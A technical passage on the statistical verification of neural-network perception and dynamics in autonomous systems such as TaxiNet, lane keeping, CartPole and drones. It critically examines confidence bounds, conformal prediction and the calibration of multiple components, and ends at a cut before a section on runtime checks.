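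Dean and colleagues bound the error at individual states by making a stronger assumption, that the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a training point. At a distance d from a point where the network was wrong by 2 centimetres, the error is then at most 2 centimetres plus S times d. They claim nothing beyond a certain radius, and they design the controller to keep the car close to states it has data for. The bound holds at every state within that radius, including ones that no run has visited. To estimate S, they need densely spaced samples around each training point, and they have to assume that the camera and the network respond smoothly between the samples.

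## Taxiing aircraft and lane keeping: proving first how much perception error is safe

In the Mountain Car experiment, the engineers first bounded the network's error and then computed where the car could go. Engineers can also reverse the order by using a verifier to compute how much error a controller tolerates before collecting any data. They then only have to count how often the network's error exceeds that limit.

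A car that steers itself along a lane makes a simple example. Let d be its distance to the right of the lane's centre, with negative values to the left. A network estimates this distance from a camera image with error e, so the estimate is d + e. At each step, the controller shifts the car back by half the estimate, which leaves it at

d − (d + e)/2 = (d − e)/2.

The car has to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre. If it starts within that range and the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, each step keeps it there. A larger error can be unsafe. If the car is 0.5 metres to the right of the centre and the estimate is 0.6 metres too low, the next step leaves it 0.55 metres from the centre. The tolerated error is therefore 0.5 metres, which follows from the controller and the requirement alone.

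Suppose the engineers now record 2,000 runs, and the error exceeds 0.5 metres at some point in 3 of them. The exact binomial bound gives a failure probability of at most about 0.39% at 95% confidence. Together with the proof, this means the car stays within 0.5 metres of the centre with probability at least 99.6%, at the same confidence.

The binomial formula assumes that runs fail independently, each with the same unknown probability. This is correct here because the engineers set the threshold before they saw the runs. Suppose instead that they notice that all three bad runs contain underestimates in right-hand bends, and retune the controller to tolerate those. The same 2,000 runs now contain no failures, and the formula gives a bound of 0.15%. That bound is invalid because the engineers fitted the tolerance to these runs, and new runs may go wrong in other ways. They need new data, or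 they have to list the candidate controllers before seeing the runs and divide the 5% among them. With two candidates, no failures in 2,000 runs gives a bound of 0.18%.

A tolerance of 0.5 metres everywhere is stricter than necessary. The new position is safe whenever d − e lies between −1 and 1, so the permitted error depends on where the car is. At the centre, the network can be wrong by a metre in either direction. At the right-hand limit, it can overestimate the distance by 1.5 metres but underestimate it by only 0.5. The least restrictive condition that still guarantees safety is called the weakest assumption.

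Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois derive similar conditions, which they call perception contracts, for lane keeping. A contract lists, for each state, the estimates that the controller may receive. The controller must be safe with every estimate on the list, and the list must include what the real network produces. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes a contract for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. The requirement concerns a tracking error, which can be the distance from the lane's centre alone or can also include the heading, and each choice leads to a different contract.

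According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), such contracts have been used to prove that a car stays within its lane, but whether the network satisfies the contract has only been checked against data. That check is the same kind of count as the 3 in 2,000. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out that a contract gives no measure of how safe the system is when the network violates it.

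### What TaxiNet may get wrong

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest assumption for this system automatically. In their simplest model, the aircraft's position is left, centre or right, its heading is left, straight or right, and the controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. The algorithm starts by allowing the network to output any estimate. It marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, then works backwards. It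 rules out an estimate if the resulting command leads to a marked state, or to a state from which no later estimates could keep the aircraft out of a marked one. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. The calculation uses no images, so it applies to any network.

For example, when the aircraft is on the right and heading right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left if the network outputs the correct estimate, "right, heading straight" or "centre, heading right". The controller's action is therefore still safe if the network misclassifies the right side as the centre or a right heading as straight, but not if it makes both errors at once.

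The next table shows how often the network stays within these limits. It combines the tolerated estimates with the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on 11,108 images from Boeing. Like their model, it treats position and heading errors as independent.

| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 65% | 100% |
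| Centre, heading left | straight or right | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, heading right | straight or left | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | straight or right | 22% | 99% |
| Right, straight | straight or left | 41% | 88% |
| Left, heading left | right | 31% | 97% |
| Right, heading right | left | 31% | 74% |

The network is equally accurate in the last two rows, but its mistakes have very different consequences. Nearly all of them still produce the right command when the aircraft drifts left, while about one estimate in four leads directly to a violation when it drifts right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference. Boeing has used the derived conditions to help write requirements for the network.

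During taxiing, nobody knows the aircraft's true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive an assumption that refers only to the sequence of the network's estimates. A monitor can check this assumption and stop the aircraft before a forbidden estimate takes effect. The monitor has 7 states for three positions and 301 states for 101 positions, and computing the larger one took 82 seconds. If the model of the aircraft is right, the monitor guarantees safety however inaccurate the network is. But as the run gets longer, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft tends to 1, though more slowly if the network is more accurate.

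### From a table of errors to a probability

A probabilistic model checker can also compute the probability that the whole system fails. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet with five positions instead of three. It replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate. For instance, the aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of the images. The network classified the heading as straight in 4,748 of them (a probability of 67.5%), as left in 2,139 (30.4%) and as right in 148 (2.1%).

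Adding the controller and the aircraft's movements turns this into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The program PRISM then computes the probability of reaching an error state within a chosen number of steps.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. With probability 26.6%, the controller turns right, usually because the network has wrongly estimated the heading as left. The aircraft is then to the right and heading right. From there, the controller turns right again with probability 3.7%, usually because the network outputs "centre, heading left", and the aircraft has then turned too far. The probability of both mistakes is 26.6% × 3.7%, or about 1.0%, and the other routes to an error within two commands add almost nothing. After three commands, the model gives a 1.7% probability of having turned too far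 and a 0.9% probability of having left the taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also test a guard that rejects an image and takes another if the activity of certain neurons suggests the estimate is unreliable. It rejects 18% of images. The same calculation, using the error table for the remaining images, gives 0.8% and 0.4%, less than half the original values.

These probabilities depend more on how the model is built than on how the aircraft behaves. With three positions, a single turn takes the aircraft from the centre to an outermost position, so the probability of an error within two commands is 7.7%, compared with 1.0% with five positions. A real aircraft would presumably receive many more corrections before it travelled that far.

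### Putting intervals on the entries

The entries in the table are estimates, and some are based on few images. Only 629 images show the aircraft in the outermost position on the right. The network mistook none of them for the left side, but a true error rate of up to 0.47% is compatible with this at 95% confidence.

The remedy is to replace each entry with a confidence interval and have the model checker use the worst values within the intervals. In the two-command example, six error rates account for almost all of the result. If the engineers use intervals that cover all six with 95% confidence and take the worst end of each, the calculated probability of turning too far rises from 1.0% to about 1.4%.

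This calculation takes much more computation for longer runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT, which first writes the failure probability as a formula in the unknown rates. Within two hours, it could handle runs of no more than three commands. They also had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, although this barely changed the result in the one case they could compare.

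Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, include the confidence intervals in the model, as an interval Markov decision process. Their example is an emergency brake that uses an object detector, YOLO11, to recognize a parked car. They divide the distance to the car into bins and compute an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They split the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the bins, so by the union bound they have at least 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct.

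These intervals cover only the average detection rate in a bin, and the detector does worse at the bin's far end than at its near end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. The guarantee assumes that the curve doesn't understate this change.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs, so the true crash rate is between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The model's predicted range contained this whole interval for every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained the interval only for narrow bins, and with single estimates instead of intervals, it never did.

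The guarantee in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) is that, with confidence 1 − α over the data, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. In their tests, this bound can be far below the real success rate. For a simulated vehicle driving to a waypoint, the guaranteed probability was only 58%, although all 4,000 test runs succeeded. The bound also depends heavily on the size of the grid cells. Reducing the cell width from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability from 6.7% to 69.5%.

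They also apply the method to Mountain Car and report a 99.9% guarantee that the car reaches the top. But the car starts at positions such as 0.2, which is already on the final slope, and at maximum speed, whereas Geng and colleagues could start their car at rest in the valley.

The stated confidence may also be too high. The published algorithm divides α only among the possible estimates at each state. A union bound over the whole model would also require dividing it among the states.

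### When errors last for several frames

All these models assume that, given the true state, the error in one frame is independent of the error in the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly require the data to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Successive video frames seldom meet this condition. If low sun or worn paint causes an error in one frame, it will probably still cause one a tenth of a second later.

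This can change the result greatly. Suppose a network misreads 1% of frames, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that three given frames are all misread is one in a million. If each misreading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, which is about 8,000 times as high even though the error table is the same.

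Lasting errors can also make a system safer than the model predicts. Suppose 1% of frames are misread and a single misreading is enough to cause an accident. If the errors were independent, 63% of runs of 100 frames would end in an accident. If the same errors were grouped into bursts, only about 10% would.

TaxiNet's guard depends heavily on image rejections being independent. It gives up only after rejecting ten images in a row, which would have a probability of 0.179 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 30 million, if the rejections were independent. But if the sun causes the first rejection, the other nine images will probably be rejected too.

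Watson and colleagues show how much lighting, a lasting condition, affects TaxiNet. The network gets the heading right in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. For each lighting condition, the researchers build a separate error table and compute the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps. They assume the least favourable starting distribution in which the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of being lined up with the centreline.

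| Lighting | Probability of an error within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Using one table amounts to choosing the lighting at random again at every step. This has little effect on the average failure rate here. The overall accuracy for headings implies that roughly 57% of the images are dark, and if the same share of whole runs took place in the dark, about 33% of runs would fail. But 30.7% is a poor guide for any particular run, since it is ten times too high in good light and far too low in the dark. Separate tables fix this only for conditions that someone has thought to separate. Within the dark runs, the model still treats successive errors as independent.

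Confidence intervals have the same problem. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images for their brake model, but from only 500 runs. A bin 5 metres wide contains about nine images per run. If the detector recognized the car in either all nine images or none of them in each run, the bin would hold 500 independent observations instead of about 4,300, and its interval should be three times as wide.

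Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, let each error rate vary within its interval from step to step. This allows for some dependence between frames, but only if the rates stay within their intervals, which rules out a misreading rate that jumps from 1% to 90% after the first mistake.

Counting whole runs avoids the assumption, because only the runs have to be independent. The count of 3 bad runs in 2,000 already reflects any errors that lasted for several frames. But it applies only to the controller used in those runs. A different controller would take the car to different places, where the network might make more mistakes. As Scarbro and Mangal point out, error rates recorded separately for each state don't depend on how often the system visits that state, so engineers can change the controller and keep the table of rates.

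## A control policy verified on a learned model of the dynamics

In the car and aircraft examples so far, the engineers trusted the equations of motion and bounded the error of the perception network. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the controller receives the exact state of the system but that the equations of motion are unknown. The paper names the exact-state assumption as the main open problem. A neural network learns from recorded runs to predict the system's next state, and conformal prediction bounds the network's error.

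One test system is CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving left and right. The pole must stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical, and the cart within 2.4 metres of the middle. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each run starts with all four at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds. A small neural network, the policy, decides how to push the cart. The engineers want to know how likely the policy is to keep both the cart and the pole within these limits for K steps.

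### A tube around each predicted run

From a given start, the learned model predicts K steps ahead, using each predicted state to predict the next. For calibration, the engineers run the real system from random starts with the same policy and record the distance between the true and predicted states at each step. Conformal prediction turns these errors into bounds η₁, …, η_K. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new run stays within η_t of its prediction at every step t. The states within these bounds form a tube around the predicted run. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the start counts as verified.

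The real system may behave randomly, while the model predicts a single next state. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because the measured error includes the randomness.

The proof is much easier than in Mountain Car, where Verisig had to compute how an error at one step could affect all the later ones. Here, the calibration runs already measure how much error has accumulated by each step. For CartPole, the check is whether the predicted angle, plus or minus η_t, is still within 0.2 radians, and a similar check applies to the cart's position. For more complicated limits, Ma and colleagues point to α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier.

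The drawback is that each tube covers only one starting state, and there are infinitely many. Ma and colleagues therefore check 2,000 random starting states and estimate what share of all of them would pass. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* avoids this step. Its verifier bounds the model's predictions from every state in the starting set at once, so after the conformal widening the stated probability is simply 1 − δ. This is practical because the learned model is linear after a change of coordinates. However long the run, the only nonlinear parts the verifier has to handle are the two networks that convert the state into the new coordinates and back. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the whole computation took 0.7 seconds for 200 steps. With a nonlinear model and policy, the computed sets of reachable states usually grow too quickly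 for such long runs.

Ma and colleagues train the policy and the model together in a loop called ReCORS. Each round collects runs with the current policy, retrains the model on them, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward while keeping the predicted tubes clear of unsafe states. An extra network estimates the width of the tubes during training, but the final bounds come from the calibration runs. The claim doesn't depend on how well the training works, as long as the engineers freeze the policy and the model before calibrating and use runs of the final policy to calibrate.

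### Multiplying the two probabilities

Let N be the number of starts checked and v the share of them that pass. With δ for the allowed failure probability of the tube and 1 − β for the confidence in the sample of starts (the paper uses α and δ), Theorem 1 of the paper is:

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/β) / (2N))) × (1 − δ) × (1 − β).

The first factor is a lower bound on the share of all starts that would pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound with confidence 1 − β. The second factor is the probability that a run stays in its tube, and the third is 1 − β.

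Ma and colleagues use δ = 0.1, N = 2,000 and β = 0.05, which makes the square-root term 0.0304. If all 2,000 starts pass, the theorem gives 0.9696 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.829, the highest probability it can guarantee with these settings, however good the policy is.

The third factor doesn't belong in the product. It accounts for the random draw of the 2,000 starts, which has no effect on the next run. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, had used the same inequality with 1 − β as a confidence level. They knew the equations of motion and used a generative network in place of the camera. Their verifier covered every image this network could produce, so a verified start was certain to be safe if the network could come close enough to every real image. They then had to estimate only one probability, the share of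 verified starts. Treating 1 − β as a confidence level in the new theorem too would raise its maximum from 0.829 to 0.873.

The second factor, 1 − δ, is a more serious problem. Multiplying by it is correct if a run from a verified start stays in its tube with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes this holds for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. (As printed, the assumption is that the tube avoids the unsafe states with this probability from every start. That would leave little to verify, and the argument requires the run to stay in the tube.)

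The failures may be concentrated on particular starts, as the robot's were on glass walls. Better calibration can't rule this out. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that any method guaranteeing coverage at each value of a continuous input, for every distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. An infinitely wide tube would include unsafe states, so no start would pass. To get the guarantee the theorem assumes, the engineers would have to make an assumption about the system, for example that the size of the error changes smoothly with the starting state.

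### Adding the failures instead

Average coverage is enough for a different rule. The tube of a verified start contains no unsafe states, so a run can only become unsafe if its start was not verified or if it leaves its tube. By the union bound,

P(unsafe) ≤ P(start not verified) + P(run leaves its tube).

The conformal guarantee limits the last term to δ, whichever starts the failures come from. If all 2,000 starts pass, the sum is 0.0304 + 0.1 = 0.1304, so the system is safe with probability at least 0.870, at 95% confidence. This is more than the theorem's 0.829, so in this best case the published figure is a valid lower bound, although the published proof doesn't establish it.

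The difference matters when many starts fail the check. Suppose exactly half of all starts are verified and δ = 0.1. Of 1,000 runs, 500 begin at a verified start and 100 leave their tubes. If 50 of those 100 began at verified starts, 450 runs are certain to be safe, which matches the product 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But if all 100 began at verified starts, only 400 runs are certain to be safe. The additive rule allows for this case and gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. In general, the product is too high by δ times the share of unverified starts.

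Such a concentration of failures is plausible because the model is used to select the verified starts. A start passes if the model predicts a safe run, and some starts will pass only because the model's errors make the run look safer than it is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the same problem for drug candidates. If researchers follow up only the candidates with a high predicted effect, the intervals for those candidates may contain the true effect much less often than the stated probability. In CartPole, failures could instead be rarer among verified starts, since the model may be most accurate for the calm runs that pass most easily. Ma and colleagues don't report coverage separately for verified starts.

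The next table compares the two rules for N = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, including the sampling allowance of 0.0304.

| Share of the 2,000 starts verified | Theorem 1 | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| 70% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

Above about 72%, the unnecessary factor of 0.95 more than offsets the unjustified multiplication. Below that, the theorem's guarantee is stronger than average coverage supports.

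An operator might check every start and let the system run only from verified ones. The probability of failure among verified starts can then be as high as δ divided by the fraction of starts that pass. With δ = 0.1, up to 20% of the permitted runs may leave their tubes if half of all starts pass. If only a tenth pass, the bound rises to 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

One remedy is to calibrate more strictly. With δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 90% in any group that makes up half of the starts. The 0.45 would then be justified if half of the starts still passed with the resulting wider tubes. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does substantially better if it has to work for every group of that size and every distribution.

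Another option is to calibrate only on runs from verified starts, which are comparable with the runs that matter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that calibrating on selected cases gives the stated coverage for new cases selected by the same rule. But calibration sets the tube's width, which determines which starts pass. The engineers could use separate runs to compute a provisional tube, fix the group of starts that pass with it, and then calibrate on runs from that group. If the whole group still passes with the final tube, they can multiply the group's share of starts by 1 − δ. If half of the starts are in the group, about 500 of 1,000 calibration runs would remain, which is plenty for δ = 0.1.

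Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, study a simulated racing drone and avoid the multiplication by bounding the probability that a start is certified as safe but is unsafe. Adding the share of uncertified starts gives a bound on the probability that a start is unsafe. Their proof has a gap, because it treats the bounds for single time steps as if they all held together with the same probability as a single bound. Strictly, it should add the failure probabilities over the steps.

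### What the same data could support

Hoeffding's inequality gives a very conservative bound when every start passes. With no failures among 2,000 starts, the exact binomial bound on the share of unverified starts is 0.15%, compared with 3.04% from Hoeffding's inequality. With the binomial bound, the additive rule gives almost 90%, and nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the choice of δ.

Hoeffding's margin does have one advantage: engineers don't have to choose the number of steps K beforehand, as they do with the exact binomial bound. Ma and colleagues plot the guaranteed probability against K, so a reader may pick a horizon after seeing the curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about estimated distributions, shows that the same margin of 0.0304 applies to all horizons at once, as long as the tubes stay the same.

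The 95% confidence accounts only for the random sampling of the 2,000 starts, and the tube's 10% failure probability is an average over calibration sets. For one of their two methods, Ma and colleagues compute the tube from 900 runs, so the bound is the 811th smallest score. By the Beta distribution, that particular tube's failure probability is at most 12.0% with 97.5% confidence. If the other 2.5% of the allowed 5% chance of error is assigned to the sample of starts, the exact bound on unverified starts becomes 0.18%. The system is then safe with probability at least 87.8%, at 95% confidence over both samples together.

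### Seven test systems

Ma and colleagues test ReCORS in seven simulated settings. Six have linear safety limits: CartPole, lane following, a drone in two dimensions, a drone in three, a car that drives to a goal between hazards, and a running robot with a speed limit. The seventh has a nonlinear limit, requiring the two-dimensional drone to stay at least 0.5 units from moving obstacles. They use 1,000 calibration runs and compare ReCORS's policies with those of five other methods for safe reinforcement learning.

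In CartPole, the ReCORS policy has a high guaranteed probability of safety through at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the other policies has a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Only ReCORS trains its policy to be easy to verify, so the other policies' tubes may reach the limits long before the pole does. Ma and colleagues therefore also count violations in much longer simulations, where the ReCORS policies rarely violate the limits. In every setting, they are either far safer than the alternatives or about as safe as the best of them.

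For the drones, two competing methods, RESPO and CRPO, have safety guarantees that last about as long as those of ReCORS. But their drones have learned to stay roughly where they are, and they earn almost no reward. It is easy to guarantee the safety of a system that does nothing, so comparing the methods requires looking at reward as well as safety. ReCORS doesn't always earn the most reward. With the running robot, for example, CRPO and another method earn more but are less safe.

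Ma and colleagues compute the tubes in two ways. One divides δ equally among the steps, and the other uses the time-weighted scores of Cleaveland and colleagues. The two methods give mostly the same guarantees, and dividing δ works better for the two-dimensional drone. This is surprising, because with 50 steps and 1,000 calibration runs, dividing δ sets each step's bound to the second-largest error in the data.

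Their explanation is that their trained systems have similar errors at all steps, so the best weights are nearly equal, which they treat as equivalent to the union bound. But equal weights alone don't make the methods agree. With equal weights, 89 of the 900 calibration runs may exceed the bound at some step, whereas dividing δ allows only one run in 1,000 to exceed it at any given step. The tubes would be similar if large errors occurred at different steps in different runs. That seems unlikely when each prediction builds on the one before, because a large error usually persists through later steps. The results more probably look similar because the graphs show how many starts pass, not how wide the tubes are. Even a needlessly wide tube fits within the limits if the predicted runs stay far from them.

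## Several learned components: adding failure probabilities or calibrating jointly

Each proof so far relied on one learned component, such as a position estimator or a model of the dynamics. A self-driving car usually has several. A detector estimates where the vehicle ahead is, a motion predictor estimates where it will be in a few seconds, and a dynamics model predicts where the car itself will be. Suppose engineers compute an error bound for each component at δ = 5%, and a verifier proves that the two vehicles don't collide as long as all three errors stay within their bounds. To apply the composition rule, the engineers need the probability that all three bounds hold in the same run.

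The three separate guarantees don't determine the probability that all three bounds hold. If the bounds always fail in the same runs, all three hold in 95% of runs. If no two of them ever fail in the same run, the failures add up to 15% and all three hold in 85%. By the union bound, the probability can't be lower than 85%, so that is the most the engineers can claim.

To claim 95%, developers can divide δ = 0.05 among the parts, as Geng and colleagues divided δ among stretches of track. With m parts and equal shares, each bound may fail with probability δ/m, and a finite bound needs at least m/δ − 1 calibration runs per part. That is 19 runs for one part, 59 for three and 199 for ten. Different teams can calibrate the parts on different data, but they still have to give each part the inputs it will get in use. If the motion predictor works from the detector's estimates, calibrating it on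 hand-labelled positions will usually make its errors look too small.

Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.95³, or 85.7%, which is correct if the parts fail independently. Engineers can rarely show that they do, and here the assumption raises the result by only 0.7 percentage points. For a 95% claim, it would let each bound fail with probability 1.70% instead of 1.67%, which reduces the calibration runs needed from 59 to 58.

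Independence matters much more when a design relies on redundancy. Suppose a car is safe as long as either its camera or its laser scanner is accurate, and each fails in 5% of runs. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 0.25% of runs. If fog causes all the failures of both sensors, they fail together in 5% of runs, 20 times as often.

### One score for all the parts

Instead of dividing δ, engineers can calibrate the parts jointly by applying the single-score method of Cleaveland and colleagues to parts rather than time steps. For each run, they divide every part's error by a scale chosen for that part and use the largest result as the run's only score. Each part's error bound is the conformal bound on this score times the part's scale, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. For a probability of 95%, 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound,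 however many parts there are.

Joint calibration requires runs in which all the components operated together and all their errors were recorded. Separate tests of the detector and the dynamics model can't supply this data, and replacing one component means calibrating everything again.

As with the weights for time steps, any positive scales fixed before calibration give a valid guarantee, but poorly chosen ones give large bounds. Without scaling, a detector that is wrong by centimetres would get the same bound of several metres as the motion predictor.

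Lindemann and colleagues suggest dividing each error by the largest one seen in a separate set of runs. On predicted pedestrian paths, bounds scaled this way and bounds with optimized weights both held in 94.6% of cases, against a target of 95%. The optimized weights gave smaller bounds but took about 500 times as long to compute, though still less than a tenth of a second. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) adds offsets to the score and chooses them by mixed-integer programming to minimize the average bound.

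### When unequal shares or joint calibration help

Suppose the proof for the car works if the sum of the three errors is small enough. Let the probability that an error exceeds x be e^(−x/s), with s = 50 centimetres for the motion predictor and 5 centimetres for each of the other two parts. The table shows how small a sum the engineers could guarantee with 95% probability if they had plenty of data. The last column gives the minimum number of runs needed for finite bounds.

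| Method | Guaranteed sum of errors | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of δ | 246 cm | 59 per part |
| Shares of δ in proportion to s | 214 cm | 23 for the predictor, 239 for each other part |
| Joint calibration, independent errors | 245 cm | 19 joint runs |
| Joint calibration, errors that rise and fall together | 180 cm | 19 joint runs |

Unequal shares help because the parts have different errors. Each bound is s × ln(1/share), so doubling a part's share lowers its bound by 0.69s, which is 35 centimetres for the predictor but only 3.5 for the detector. The sum is smallest when the shares are in proportion to s, here 10 to 1 to 1, but the parts with small shares then need four times as much data as before. Joint calibration can make the same trade-off by giving the predictor a smaller scale than its typical error. Either way, the engineers have to choose the shares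 or scales on separate data.

Joint calibration gains almost nothing here if the errors are independent. Dividing δ is wasteful only to the extent that several bounds fail in the same run, and independent bounds with small failure probabilities rarely fail together. The gain is large when the same runs are difficult for every component. This is usually true of errors at successive time steps, which most of the published comparisons study. Engineers would have to check whether it is also true of a detector and a dynamics model.

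How much joint calibration shrinks the bounds also depends on how the errors are distributed. Cleaveland and colleagues predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet as well as pedestrian paths. Joint calibration shrank the bounds less for the jet than for the pedestrians, whose prediction errors have a longer tail. Dividing δ by the number of steps moves each bound further into the tail, where errors are much larger if the tail is long.

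### A language pipeline with three stages

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, jointly calibrates three separate components of a program that extracts information from text. The first finds names in a sentence, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organization. Each component produces a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the component is less confident. Kotte calibrates a single threshold on the largest of the three scores, without rescaling them. The program accepts a sentence if none of its three scores exceeds the threshold.

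The data are English news sentences, up to 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. Results are averaged over five resamplings. The table shows how often all three stages stayed within their thresholds. The numbers in brackets are average set sizes, or how many possible answers a stage has to list to stay within its threshold.

| Target | Calibration sentences | Each stage calibrated to the full target | Union bound | Joint calibration |
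|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 87.0% (1.005) | 96.4% (1.271) | 93.4% (1.122) |
| 90% | 500 | 86.5% (1.000) | 93.9% (1.142) | 93.4% (1.122) |
| 90% | 1,000 | 86.5% (1.083) | 93.4% (1.083) | 96.4% (1.083) |
| 95% | 1,000 | 90.8% (1.083) | 96.5% (1.083) | 96.4% (1.083) |
| 80% | 1,000 | 65.7% (1.001) | 88.7% (1.083) | 76.6% (1.011) |

Calibrating each stage to the full target isn't enough to reach that target jointly. In a further test with up to six artificial stages at 90% each, joint coverage fell to about 53% with all six, which is the product of the six individual rates.

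Kotte's main result is in the third row, where joint calibration has higher coverage than the union bound with sets of the same size. But the extra coverage is not an advantage, because the aim is to reach the target with small sets. By Kotte's theorem, coverage for the 90% target should average between 90% and 90.1% with 1,000 calibration sentences, unless many scores are tied. The reported coverage of 96.4% is far above this and is the same for the 95% target, so both targets probably led to the same threshold.

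This may be because the last stage's scores cluster around 0.01 for common types and 0.77 for rare ones. If the upper cluster sets the shared threshold, the first stage gets a much looser limit than it needs, even though all the scores run from 0 to 1.

The set sizes at 1,000 sentences hardly help to compare the methods, since they are identical even where coverage differs by ten percentage points. The first row, with 200 sentences, is better evidence for joint calibration, which gives sets 12% smaller than the union bound's while keeping coverage above the target. A reduction like this is expected because the union bound uses the 195th smallest score for each stage, while joint calibration uses the 181st smallest of the combined scores.

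In the last row, joint calibration misses its target of 80%, probably because the test sentences are harder than the calibration sentences, so the two sets aren't exchangeable. One of Kotte's checks supports this. When Kotte pooled and reshuffled the sentences, the first stage reached 95.0% coverage for a target of 95%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, compared with only 90.6% on the original split. Kotte also tried unequal shares for the union bound. The best choice gave 83.4% coverage, with 9% for the first stage and 0.5% for each of the others. Those shares guarantee at least 90% on average when the data are exchangeable.

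A more basic problem is that Kotte's formulas score the model's confidence in its own prediction. To show that the correct answer is in the set, a calibration score has to depend on how the model rates the correct answer. Computed Kotte's way, 96.4% is the share of sentences in which the program was confident enough, and some of those answers could be wrong. Kotte reports 100% coverage on Twitter posts and Wikipedia text, for both joint calibration and the union bound. If the scores measure only confidence, this means the program accepted every sentence.

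### Five drones and one radius

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, combine five error bounds by taking the largest. In their simulation, a controlled drone flies among five others and has to stay outside a ball around each one's predicted position. The score for each of the five is the largest distance between its true and predicted positions during a run. From 200 runs, they compute a bound on each drone's score that holds with probability at least 90%, at 95% confidence. They use the largest of the five bounds as the radius of every ball, so that safety holds "simultaneously for all agents".

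Using the largest bound ensures that each drone stays within the radius with probability at least 90%, but not that all five do so in the same run. If each drone strays too far in a different 10% of runs, half of all runs contain a stray drone. The five guarantees therefore support only a 50% claim for all five drones together. The confidence also falls, because when five statements each hold with 95% confidence, we can claim only 75% confidence that all of them hold.

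A 90% claim for all five drones together needs one score per run, which is the largest error across all drones and time steps. Lindemann and colleagues describe this score in their survey, scaling each drone's error separately in case some drones are harder to predict. This score needs no new data here because every simulated run includes all five drones.

The radius in this study is large enough to support the claim for all five drones under the conditions of the calibration runs, although taking the largest of five bounds doesn't prove it. To get 95% confidence from only 200 runs, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a cautious formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which selects the 198th smallest score for each drone. Each drone can then exceed the radius in at most two runs, so at most ten of the 200 runs contain a drone that exceeds it. By the exact binomial calculation, a joint bound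 can be exceeded in up to 12 runs and still support a 90% claim at 95% confidence.

This argument would fail with more data. From 1,000 runs, the same formula selects the 939th smallest score, which leaves 61 runs above the bound for each drone. Up to 305 of the 1,000 runs could then contain a stray drone.

### Checking the assumptions during a run

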